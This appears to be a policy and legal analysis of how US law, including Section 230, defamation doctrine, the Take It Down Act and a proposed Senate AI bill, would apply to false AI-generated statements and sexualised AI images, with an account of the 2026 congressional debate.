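Wolf River Electric, a solar contractor in Minnesota, noticed customers cancelling contracts in late 2024. Former customers said they had searched for the company on Google and read that it had settled a lawsuit with the state attorney general over deceptive sales. The government had never sued the company, according to PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims*. Wolf River sued Google in Minnesota state court in March 2025.

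Wolf River blames AI Overviews, the summaries that Google places above its search results. The company alleges that none of the pages the overview cited contained the accusation. One customer cancelled a $150,000 contract even after Wolf River's chief executive explained that the accusation was false.

In January 2026, a federal judge sent Wolf River's suit against Google back to state court because Google had missed the 30-day deadline for moving it to federal court. The ruling did not address defamation or Section 230. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026) explains that the 30 days began in March 2025, when Wolf River sent Google a letter claiming $24.7 million in losses. Google did not try to move the case until 9 June.

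Wolf River has a much stronger case than Walters had, because it can point to lost contracts, it is probably not a public figure, and its customers seem to have believed what they read. In a separate Illinois suit, Google argued that its disclaimers would stop ordinary users from treating AI Overviews as fact, as Mealey's reported in *Google* (2026). That argument is hard to reconcile with a customer giving up a contract because of an overview. Connor reported for the broadcaster DW that German judges held Google liable for a false overview and found that readers had no indication it might be unreliable. Google said it would appeal.

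If Wolf River is right about the cited pages, Google would also get little protection from Section 230, because no third party supplied the accusation.

### Blackburn's own complaint

In a letter to Google's chief executive on 30 October 2025, Senator Blackburn accused the company of defaming her through Gemma, a language model that developers can download and run themselves (Blackburn, 2025). When asked "Has Marsha Blackburn been accused of rape?", Gemma had produced a story in which, during her 1987 campaign for the Tennessee Senate, a state trooper alleged that she had pressured him to obtain prescription drugs and that their relationship involved "non-consensual acts". The links Gemma included led to error pages and unrelated articles. Blackburn wrote that no one had ever made such an accusation and that her campaign was in 1998.

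The letter also mentions a false story in which she publicly defended Starbuck against an accusation of child rape. A later press release refers less precisely to fabricated articles that linked both of them to "false child abuse allegations".

Blackburn called Gemma's answer "an act of defamation" and gave Google a week to explain it. She did not mention Section 230. She also alleged a "consistent pattern" of bias against conservatives, but two false stories cannot establish such a pattern without a comparison with Gemma's output about other politicians.

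According to the Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn's *Blackburn Holds Google's Feet to the Fire* (2025), Google replied that such errors were unavoidable in language models and that it had removed Gemma from AI Studio, its website for developers. Blackburn objected that developers still had their own copies of Gemma. She also noted that Google's main model, Gemini, did not invent accusations when asked the same question, and she blamed Google's "design and deployment choices".

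The comparison with Gemini would help Blackburn in a claim under the AI LEAD Act, Title VII of her draft, because it suggests that a reasonable alternative design existed. Repealing Section 230 would help her very little, since Gemma composed the story. The First Amendment would be her main obstacle.

### The constitutional rules on fault

An Alabama city commissioner won $500,000 over mistakes in a civil rights advertisement, but the Supreme Court overturned the award in *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964). It held that a public official must prove "actual malice", meaning that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. The Court later extended this rule to public figures.

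*Gertz v. Robert Welch* (1974) concerned a lawyer whom a magazine had falsely called a communist. The Court held that states could let private people recover compensation without proving actual malice, as long as the states required some fault. It still required actual malice for punitive damages and for presumed damages, which a jury awards without proof of loss. In 1985 the Court relaxed this requirement for statements about purely private matters.

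| Person defamed | Fault required for compensation | Likely example |
|---|---|---|
| Public official or public figure | Actual malice, with clear and convincing evidence | Blackburn, Starbuck, Walters |
| Private person or business, on a matter of public concern | At least negligence | Wolf River |
| Private person, on a purely private matter | Unsettled; the state may require negligence anyway | A tenant whom a chatbot falsely accuses of damaging a flat |

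Actual malice is awkward to apply to a chatbot, because usually nobody at the company reads an answer before a user does. To prove it against a company, a claimant must show that the people responsible for the publication knew it was false or were reckless about whether it was true. In practice, a public figure may have to complain first and sue only if the system repeats the accusation. Blackburn would have struggled to prove actual malice over Gemma's first answer, but her letter would make it harder for Google to deny knowing the accusation was false if Gemma repeated it.

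### Could strict liability for reputational injury survive?

Title VII of Blackburn's draft defines harm to include "financial or reputational injury." When a false accusation causes that harm, the title's strict liability ground would impose liability without fault, which *Gertz* rules out at least on matters of public concern.

Claimants might answer that they are suing over a defective product, not a defamatory statement. The Supreme Court rejected a similar move in *Hustler Magazine v. Falwell* (1988), holding that a famous preacher who sued over a parody could not avoid the actual malice rule by suing for emotional distress instead of defamation. Some courts have imposed strict liability for errors in aeronautical charts, but those cases concerned plane crashes, not damage to reputation.

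They could also argue that a chatbot's output is not speech, a question the judge in *Garcia* left open. But a false accusation damages a reputation only because readers understand it as a claim about a real person, and a court would be hard to persuade that words understood that way are not speech.

Strict liability might survive where a chatbot defames a private person on a purely private matter, such as by falsely telling a landlord that a tenant damaged an apartment, because the Supreme Court has not decided whether the Constitution requires fault in such cases. If a court struck down one application of the draft, Section 1702 would keep the rest in force, so a successful challenge to strict liability for reputational injury would not affect strict liability for physical injury.

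Title VII's claim for careless design fits the Constitution better because it requires negligence. *Walters* shows that a private claimant would need to identify a precaution the developer should have taken; evidence that every language model makes mistakes is not enough. Law360's *Amicus Warns Against Immunity, Lays Out Path Forward In ChatGPT Defamation Case* reports that an amicus brief in that case similarly urged the court to ask whether Walters had named a design decision that would have prevented the false answers about him. Public figures would also have to prove actual malice.

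The text also does not require the damaging statement to be false. Read literally, it could let someone sue over an accurate summary of their criminal record. Courts would almost certainly add a falsity requirement, but Congress could fix both problems with a separate rule for reputational injury that requires falsity and the level of fault the Constitution requires.

Companies such as Wolf River could not bring Title VII claims themselves. An attorney general could sue but might not be able to recover a company's losses, because section 731 refers to compensation "on behalf of individuals".

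### Sexual images and the suits over Grok

The suits over sexualised images from Grok involve xAI, a company that can both make an image and host it. xAI develops Grok and has owned the social network X since 2025. Users of X could give Grok a photograph and an instruction, and Grok could post the altered image as a public reply.

Section 230 probably does not protect xAI for generating such an image, for the reasons that apply to other AI output. X might argue that it only hosts the image and that xAI, a separate company, provided it. That argument would be weaker if X had built the image tool into its own service and helped decide how it worked.

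If somebody then copied the image to an unrelated social network, that network would have an ordinary Section 230 defence, so repeal would matter more to it than to xAI.

The Take It Down Act already covers some of this conduct by making it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images, authentic or forged, without consent. The maximum prison term is two years if the victim is an adult and three if the victim is a child.

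Since May 2026 the act has also required platforms that carry users' posts to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request from the victim. They must make reasonable efforts to find identical copies too. The Federal Trade Commission enforces these duties.

The act gives people in the Grok plaintiffs' position no right to sue. Its criminal provisions cover publishing an image or threatening to publish it, so they may not apply to a tool that privately delivers a forged picture to the user who asked for it. The duty to remove an image begins only after it has appeared and the victim has found it. People who want compensation from xAI therefore have to rely on other laws, such as state product liability and privacy law.

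### Title XII: a right over digital replicas

Title XII of the draft, the NO FAKES Act, would give every individual a federal right over realistic computer-generated versions of their voice or appearance. The right would cover fake advertisements and songs as well as sexual images, but not false written statements a chatbot makes about someone.

Section 1202 would not prohibit making a replica in private. It would create liability for two activities:

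- **Making an unauthorised replica available to the public.** This includes displaying, distributing or transmitting it.
- **Distributing a tool for making unauthorised replicas of particular people.** The tool must have that as its main purpose, have little other commercial use, or reach customers through marketing that promotes it for that purpose. An app that its maker sells as a way to clone a named singer's voice would qualify.

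A general image generator such as Grok would probably not count as a prohibited tool. Under Section 1202, merely distributing the generator would not make its maker liable for other people's replicas. The maker could still be liable for publishing a replica itself, but only if it knew the replica was unauthorised or deliberately avoided finding out.

That makes images that Grok posts on X a difficult case. A victim could argue that the group had published the image itself. X could reply that the image was "user uploaded material", which section 1202 defines to include material that a service carries "at the direction of" a user. If a court agreed, X would be liable only if it had received a notice or court order, or had deliberately avoided receiving one. The user's prompt would then protect the company more under Title XII than under Section 230, where the company's own contribution to the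 content still counts even if a user also contributed. Congress should say whether the definition includes images that a platform's own AI generates.

#### Notice and removal

A platform that hosts users' replicas could avoid liability by removing them after a valid notice, which must identify the person and the material. Title XII's rules would differ from those already in force for intimate images:

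| | Take It Down Act | Title XII |
|---|---|---|
| Material | Intimate images, authentic or forged | Realistic digital replicas of a voice or appearance |
| Time to remove | 48 hours | As soon as technically and practically feasible |
| Copies | Reasonable efforts to remove known identical copies | Sites built around user uploads must also remove matching copies that users upload later |
| Can the victim sue? | No | Yes |
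| Penalty for a knowingly false notice | None | $25,000 or actual damages, whichever is greater |

A platform that broke the rules despite a good-faith effort to follow them would owe the greater of $25,000 per work or the victim's actual losses plus the platform's profits. For a platform that made no such effort, the per-work amount could reach $750,000. A platform that reasonably believed the material was not a replica would owe only actual damages.

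Title XII has exceptions for news, documentaries, commentary, satire and parody, but they do not cover sexually explicit replicas. Labelling a replica as AI-made would not be a defence. A platform that received a complaint about a political parody would still have to judge whether the exception applied, and removing the parody would usually be safer than leaving it up. The penalty for false notices would discourage some bad complaints, but not honest mistakes about what counts as satire.

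#### Section 230 before repeal

Title VII would leave Section 230 available as a defence until repeal, but Title XII would not. The draft classifies Title XII as a law "pertaining to intellectual property", and Section 230 already exempts intellectual property claims. Someone depicted in a replica could therefore sue the platform that hosts it without waiting out the two years before repeal. Appeals courts have split over whether the exemption covers state laws on the use of a person's likeness, and the clause would also avoid that dispute.

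The start date is less clear. Title XII would take effect 180 days after enactment, but section 1202 applies liability to conduct "after the date of enactment". A victim might argue that once the title took effect, they could sue over a replica published during those 180 days. After Section 230 ended, the intellectual property clause would have no effect, but Title XII's own protections for platforms would remain.

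### One false summary under three sets of rules

Suppose a search company's AI summary of a restaurant contains two false sentences. The first accurately repeats a diner's review, which accuses the chef of knowingly serving spoiled fish. The second states that the city has closed the kitchen, a claim the model invented. The chef, who owns the restaurant personally and is not a public figure, complains on 1 June. The company leaves the summary up, and on 15 June a couple cancel a $20,000 wedding booking.

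| | The repeated accusation about fish | The invented closure |
|---|---|---|
| Present law | Section 230 probably bars the claim, even after the complaint | Section 230 almost certainly does not apply; the chef can sue under state law and must prove at least negligence |
| After repeal alone | The chef can sue under state law and must prove at least negligence | No real change |
| After repeal with Title VII | The chef can add a federal design claim, but an accurate summary may not show a defect | The chef can add a federal design claim and propose a safeguard against unsupported accusations |

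The result today could depend on which sentence made the couple cancel. The chef would probably recover nothing from the search engine if they cancelled because of the fish. But if they cancelled because they thought the kitchen had closed, the chef could seek the $20,000, using the 1 June complaint as evidence that the company should have checked.

Repeal would let the chef seek the money in either case. The search engine's operator could still argue that it had acted reasonably, particularly if it had no easy way to verify the accusation.

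Title VII would also give the chef more time to sue than many states allow for defamation, and a chance to recover legal fees. Its strict liability ground would probably not help, because the safety of a restaurant's food is a matter of public concern and *Gertz* would require the chef to prove fault. If a company owned the restaurant and lost the booking, the company could not bring the Title VII claim.

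## The case for and against repeal, and where Congress stands

Repealing Section 230 would let the chef sue over an AI summary that repeated a diner's lie. It would also remove a defence from every review site, forum and online encyclopedia whose users write about other people. Blackburn thinks the change is worth making. Few other senators supported repeal when the Commerce Committee debated Section 230 on 18 March 2026, the day she released her draft.

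### Blackburn's argument

Blackburn spoke last at that hearing. According to Lima-Strong (2026), in *Transcript*, she said she had "grown to be in support of sunsetting and removing 230" because large technology companies had proved unable to police themselves. The next month Blackburn (2026), in *America Needs One Rulebook for Artificial Intelligence*, compared them with airlines, restaurants and makers of coffee pots, all of which must keep their customers safe. Her argument runs as follows:

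1. Other industries owe their customers a duty of care, so they must take reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm.
2. Section 230 excuses technology companies from that duty.
3. AI is making the harm worse.
4. Congress should therefore repeal Section 230.

The article covers other industries and AI but never mentions Section 230, although the draft it promotes would repeal that law.

Most makers of physical products do owe such a duty, but technology is not the only exception. Congress has barred most suits against gun makers over crimes others commit with their guns, and it sends most vaccine injury claims to a compensation fund. The First Amendment also protects publishers and bookshops from most claims over the ideas in their books. Daphne Keller, a Stanford legal scholar who once worked for Google, told the committee that much of the harmful material online is lawful speech. Congress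 could not order platforms to remove it or show it to fewer people, with or without Section 230.

Matthew Bergman, one of Garcia's lawyers, said his suits against social media companies are about features such as endless scrolling, not ideas. In his view, the algorithms would addict children just as well with "moon beams and rainbows". He would not hold a platform liable if a 12-year-old girl went looking for material that promotes anorexia, but he would if the platform showed it to her unasked to keep her watching. The distinction is sensible, but the harm in his example still depends on the content, because a girl who watched endless rainbows might lose sleep but would hardly develop an eating disorder.

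Section 230 blocks some suits against technology companies and not others. The plaintiffs in the California and New Mexico social media cases won while it was in force, and Blackburn's article cites their verdicts as a sign of momentum. But a court dismissed a suit by one of Bergman's clients, a 12-year-old girl who, he said, met her rapist through Snapchat's friend recommendations. When a senator asked how his firm avoids dismissal under Section 230, Bergman said it does so "sometimes, not other times".

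Blackburn's claim about Section 230 is much weaker for chatbots. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation thinks the law was a mistake, while Nadine Farid Johnson of the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech group, considers it vital. Both told senators Section 230 does not cover what an AI company's own system produces. Keller, who defended the law most firmly, did not dispute this and said ordinary injury law could deal with AI output.

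Nobody at the hearing denied that AI can make things worse for children. But the chatbot harms Blackburn lists, such as sexual role-play with children and encouragement of suicide, mostly fall outside Section 230 already. Her point applies better to recommendation systems, which use AI to choose among other people's posts and which many courts protect under Section 230. Carson proposed treating those choices as the platform's own speech when their only purpose is to hold users' attention. The platform would then lose Section 230 protection for those choices but could still rely on the First Amendment.

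Keller warned against removing Section 230 protection for algorithms. At the time of *Gonzalez v. Google*, she said, at least 70 per cent of YouTube views came from recommended videos. YouTube would therefore keep anything legally risky out of its recommendations, including accusations against powerful people.

Congress can impose a duty of care without repealing Section 230, so Blackburn's points would not make repeal necessary, even if all of them were right. Title I would impose such a duty on chatbot developers. Bergman told the committee, "I don't favor the repeal," though he wants technology companies to owe the same duty as everyone else.

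Blackburn could reply that a duty does little if companies can use Section 230 to escape it. A social network might do so if a family sued it under Title VII over its recommendations. Congress could prevent that by adding a sentence to Title VII saying that Section 230 is no defence to claims under that title. The draft already does something similar for digital replicas by classing Title XII as an intellectual property law. Her argument is reasonable for the liability titles but poor for Title III.

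### Repeal as an AI measure

Full repeal would mainly affect services that carry human speech. Senator Jacky Rosen, a Nevada Democrat, raised the concern that it could endanger Wikipedia and Reddit, which rely on their users to moderate. Arnold (2026) made a similar point for the National Taxpayers Union in *Section 230 Is Essential for Preserving a Thriving Internet*, arguing that Section 230 protects platforms of all sizes. Many supporters of repeal blame social media for harming children, so they would accept that repeal is aimed at hosts. Their complaint is a coherent reason to end Section 230, but it has little to do with chatbots.

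Keller also predicted that platforms would delete lawful posts. She pointed to American copyright law and the European Union's Digital Services Act, under which platforms receive huge numbers of false complaints, some from governments and some from companies trying to hurt competitors. Platforms have strong reasons to comply. Farid Johnson expected platforms to remove accusations that later turned out to be true.

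Bergman answered that the First Amendment had protected free expression for 205 years before Congress passed Section 230. But although the First Amendment allows a platform to keep a lawful post, it does not give the platform a reason to pay lawyers to defend it, as Keller pointed out. If the platform removed the post instead, the loss would fall on the user who wrote it.

Section 230 also does not require platforms to stand up for their users. Keller's example was *Sikhs for Justice v. Facebook*, in which the plaintiffs alleged that Facebook had silenced them under pressure from the Indian government. The court held that Section 230 protected Facebook's decision. Keller thought the ruling was legally correct but "very sad", and hoped another platform would do better.

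Small companies would find the lawsuits hardest to afford. Keller cited Veoh, a video site much like YouTube. A music company sued Veoh over copyright, and Veoh won in court but went bankrupt in the process. The case shows how much litigation can cost a start-up, but Section 230 would not have protected Veoh, because it has never covered copyright claims.

In the Reason article *The TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Is Every Bit As Bad*, Brown (2025) quoted a related objection to Blackburn's December plan from Techdirt's Mike Masnick. Masnick expected the plan's duty of care to leave only a few giant AI companies able to afford the lawsuits. His warning applies better to Title VII of the March text than to Title I, under which individuals could not sue.

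Bergman thinks companies of every size should owe a duty of reasonable care. Farid Johnson suggested a compromise that would attach conditions to Section 230 for only the very largest platforms, which would have to protect users' privacy, give researchers access, and let people take their data and contacts to a rival service. Title III does not distinguish between companies by size.

Repeal would also remove an obstacle that few AI claimants have faced so far, since courts are already letting suits such as *Garcia* proceed. Carson responds that the law remains unsettled. He thought Elon Musk "probably has some 230 immunity" when Grok puts a real person's face on a naked body. Repeal would end that uncertainty, but so would the narrower clarification Carson wants.

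### Would a deadline force Congress to write a replacement?

Some supporters of repeal, including Senator Blumenthal and the House committee leaders behind the 2024 sunset draft, see a fixed end date as a way to make technology companies negotiate a replacement. Title III's two-year delay could serve the same purpose.

This argument has some merit. Congress last changed Section 230 in 2018, and years of hearings have produced no agreement on what to do next. Companies that like the current law can keep it simply by waiting, but under a deadline they would lose their immunity if Congress did not act.

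A deadline would also help anyone who wants no replacement, because they could get full repeal by blocking a compromise. Senators also want different things. At the hearing, Ted Cruz and Eric Schmitt, a Missouri Republican, wanted platforms to take down less political speech. Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, wanted them to do more about harassment and fraud. John Curtis, a Utah Republican, wanted platforms to lose their immunity if they ignored a duty of care over their algorithms.

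Schatz compared Section 230 with the law on the Federal Aviation Administration, which Congress reauthorises every five years. Congress has often missed that deadline and passed short extensions instead. It might also extend Section 230, but if it didn't, hosts would have no federal rule. A safer bill would include a replacement for Section 230 that would take effect if the talks failed.

### Who supports the draft, and who supports repeal

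In April, Senator Marsha Blackburn's office collected statements from more than twenty supporters of the draft in *Blackburn Announces Growing Momentum for TRUMP AMERICA AI Act* (2026). Many represent musicians, authors or film studios and praised the copyright provisions. Daniel Cochrane of the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative research group, called the draft "a great start" and welcomed its child safety rules. Only Jason Frost of the child-safety group Wired Human named Section 230, which he said had "enabled harms to children and families at scale".

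On the other side, the Cato Institute's *Senate Commerce Must Protect Section 230 in Order to Protect Free Speech* (2026) credited the law with removing the legal risk of moderating posts. The industry group NetChoice called the law a "critical legal firewall", according to Roll Call's *Online liability shield still a lightning rod after 30 years* (2026).

| Who | Position |
|---|---|
| Institute for Family Studies, ParentsSOS, Enough Is Enough | Support the draft; their statements do not mention Section 230 |
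| Wired Human | Supports the draft and blames Section 230 for harm to children |
| Americans for Responsible Innovation | Supports the draft; its president wants Congress to confirm that Section 230 excludes AI output |
| Matthew Bergman, Social Media Victims Law Center | Wants to reform Section 230, not repeal it |
| Knight First Amendment Institute | Opposes repeal but would accept conditions on the immunity |
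| Cato Institute, NetChoice, National Taxpayers Union | Defend Section 230 |
| R Street Institute, American Civil Liberties Union, Electronic Frontier Foundation | Opposed even the narrower 2023 bill to exclude generative AI |

Blackburn's coalition is therefore evidence of support for her package, but not of much support for its repeal title.

### The Senate hearing and the White House framework

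Roll Call reported that senators of both parties criticised Section 230 at the hearing but largely stopped short of backing full repeal. Cruz, who chaired the hearing, had once called for repeal but now opposed it. His view mattered because S. 3546, the Senate repeal bill, was before his committee, which had not yet met to consider amendments and vote on it. Two committee members, Blackburn and the Minnesota Democrat Amy Klobuchar, were cosponsors.

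On 20 March, the White House published its own framework for AI legislation, a set of non-binding recommendations. Crossan, Franco and Serafino (2026) note in *White House Releases a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* that the White House warns Congress in the framework against vague standards and open-ended liability. Blackburn's draft arguably contains both, in Title I's duty of care and Title VII's strict liability.

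*Trump and GOP Lawmakers Push for New National AI Legislation* (Lennett, 2026) describes other ways the framework is cautious. The framework opposes a new federal body to regulate AI and would leave disputes over copyrighted training data to the courts. It would also preserve states' power to enforce general laws that protect children and consumers, much as the draft would.

Blackburn says her draft would accomplish the framework's six key objectives. The law firm Alston & Bird says the two generally share priorities but differ notably on copyright, developers' liability and the repeal of Section 230. Trump had pressed Congress to repeal Section 230 about five years earlier, and he asked Blackburn to draft a framework for AI, but that doesn't necessarily mean he endorsed Title III.

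### The June talks

In June the White House was negotiating a trade with senators. Congress would block state AI laws for three years and, in return, pass the NO FAKES Act, age verification and the Kids Online Safety Act. The last of these would require social media companies to take reasonable care in designing features that minors use. Relaying an Axios report, Stan (2026) wrote in *White House offers to trade state AI preemption* that Blackburn was leading work on the text and that free-speech groups objected.

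The trade suited Blackburn, who in 2025 had helped defeat a measure to stop states from enforcing their AI laws. The Senate dropped it by 99 votes to 1. She had argued that Congress should first pass protections such as the Kids Online Safety Act. The terms that Stan listed did not include repeal of Section 230, which suggests that Blackburn was willing to negotiate without it.

The talks did not lead to a law. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the NO FAKES Act as a separate bill on 18 June, according to Ripon Advance's *Senate Judiciary Committee passes Blackburn's bipartisan NO FAKES Act* (2026). Over the summer, Cruz told Trump in the Oval Office that the wider package had no realistic chance of passing the Senate.

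On 30 September Blackburn asked the Senate to pass the NO FAKES Act by unanimous consent, and Cruz objected, as he had to Hawley's bill in 2023. Cruz had voted for the NO FAKES Act in committee, but he said it wasn't ready and might apply to satire or the AI-generated images that Trump posts. Senator Chris Coons, a Democratic cosponsor, called it "the most baked, ready-to-go AI-related bill there is", according to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026). The bill might still have passed in an ordinary vote. But if Blackburn could not pass this part of her draft quickly, the full 291-page package, which also repealed Section 230, had much poorer prospects.

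### Rival drafts

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft of their own on 4 June. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes it as mainly about model safety and jobs. The draft would require developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish how they assess "catastrophic risk", meaning a risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in property damage. Breaking its safety rules could cost a company up to $1 million a day.

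Those rules would do little for a family like Sewell Setzer's, because a single death falls far below the threshold. The House draft would also block state laws that specifically regulate AI development for three years, though states could still regulate how people use AI. Carson, whose group supports Blackburn's draft, called that preemption a "generational mistake". House Democrats rejected the House draft within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

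The House had passed a bipartisan package on children's online safety by mid-July, according to *Understanding the Debate Over Online Child Safety* (Miller, 2026). An earlier committee version had dropped the duty of care from the Kids Online Safety Act, a change Blackburn opposed.

By September, Cruz, Klobuchar and John Thune, the majority leader, were negotiating another bill, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). They also wanted a duty of care, but only for developers of the most advanced models and only to prevent catastrophes such as biological or nuclear attacks. The bill would let the government block the release of unsafe models and would override state AI laws. The negotiators had not published any text. Klobuchar cosponsors the repeal of Section 230 and Cruz opposes it, so a bill that needed both of them was unlikely to include repeal.

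### Blackburn's election and the new Congress

Blackburn does not appear to have formally introduced her draft. The news site ArcaMax reported in March that no committee had it yet and that several might claim it. In late April, she was still calling it a discussion draft.

Blackburn has little time left to introduce the draft herself. On 3 November she won the race for governor of Tennessee, beating the Democrat Jerri Green by less than three percentage points (Bacallao, 2026, *Tennessee elects Blackburn as first female governor by thin margin*). She plans to stay in the Senate until she takes office in January 2027 and will then choose her interim replacement. That person could take up the draft, but on election night she had not said whom she would pick.

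Democrats won both houses of Congress in the same elections and take control in January. Bills this Congress has not passed will lapse then, including S. 3546, the original AI LEAD Act and the NO FAKES Act. Cruz will lose the committee chairmanship that has helped him resist repeal, and half of S. 3546's ten sponsors are Democrats. But the repeal effort is losing two of those sponsors, Blackburn and Richard Durbin. Durbin, who wrote the AI LEAD Act with Hawley, did not seek re-election.

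Democratic leaders have little reason to pass a package named after Trump. They would also object to its mandatory audits of some AI systems for political bias and its ban on federal agencies buying language models that promote "diversity, equity, and inclusion". They are more likely to pursue the parts that already have sponsors in both parties as separate bills.

The NO FAKES Act and the AI LEAD Act look like better candidates for passage than repeal, because Democrats such as Schatz talk about amending Section 230, not ending it. Either bill would normally need 60 votes in the Senate, and Trump could still veto it. A veto is more likely for the AI LEAD Act, because the White House has warned about open-ended liability.
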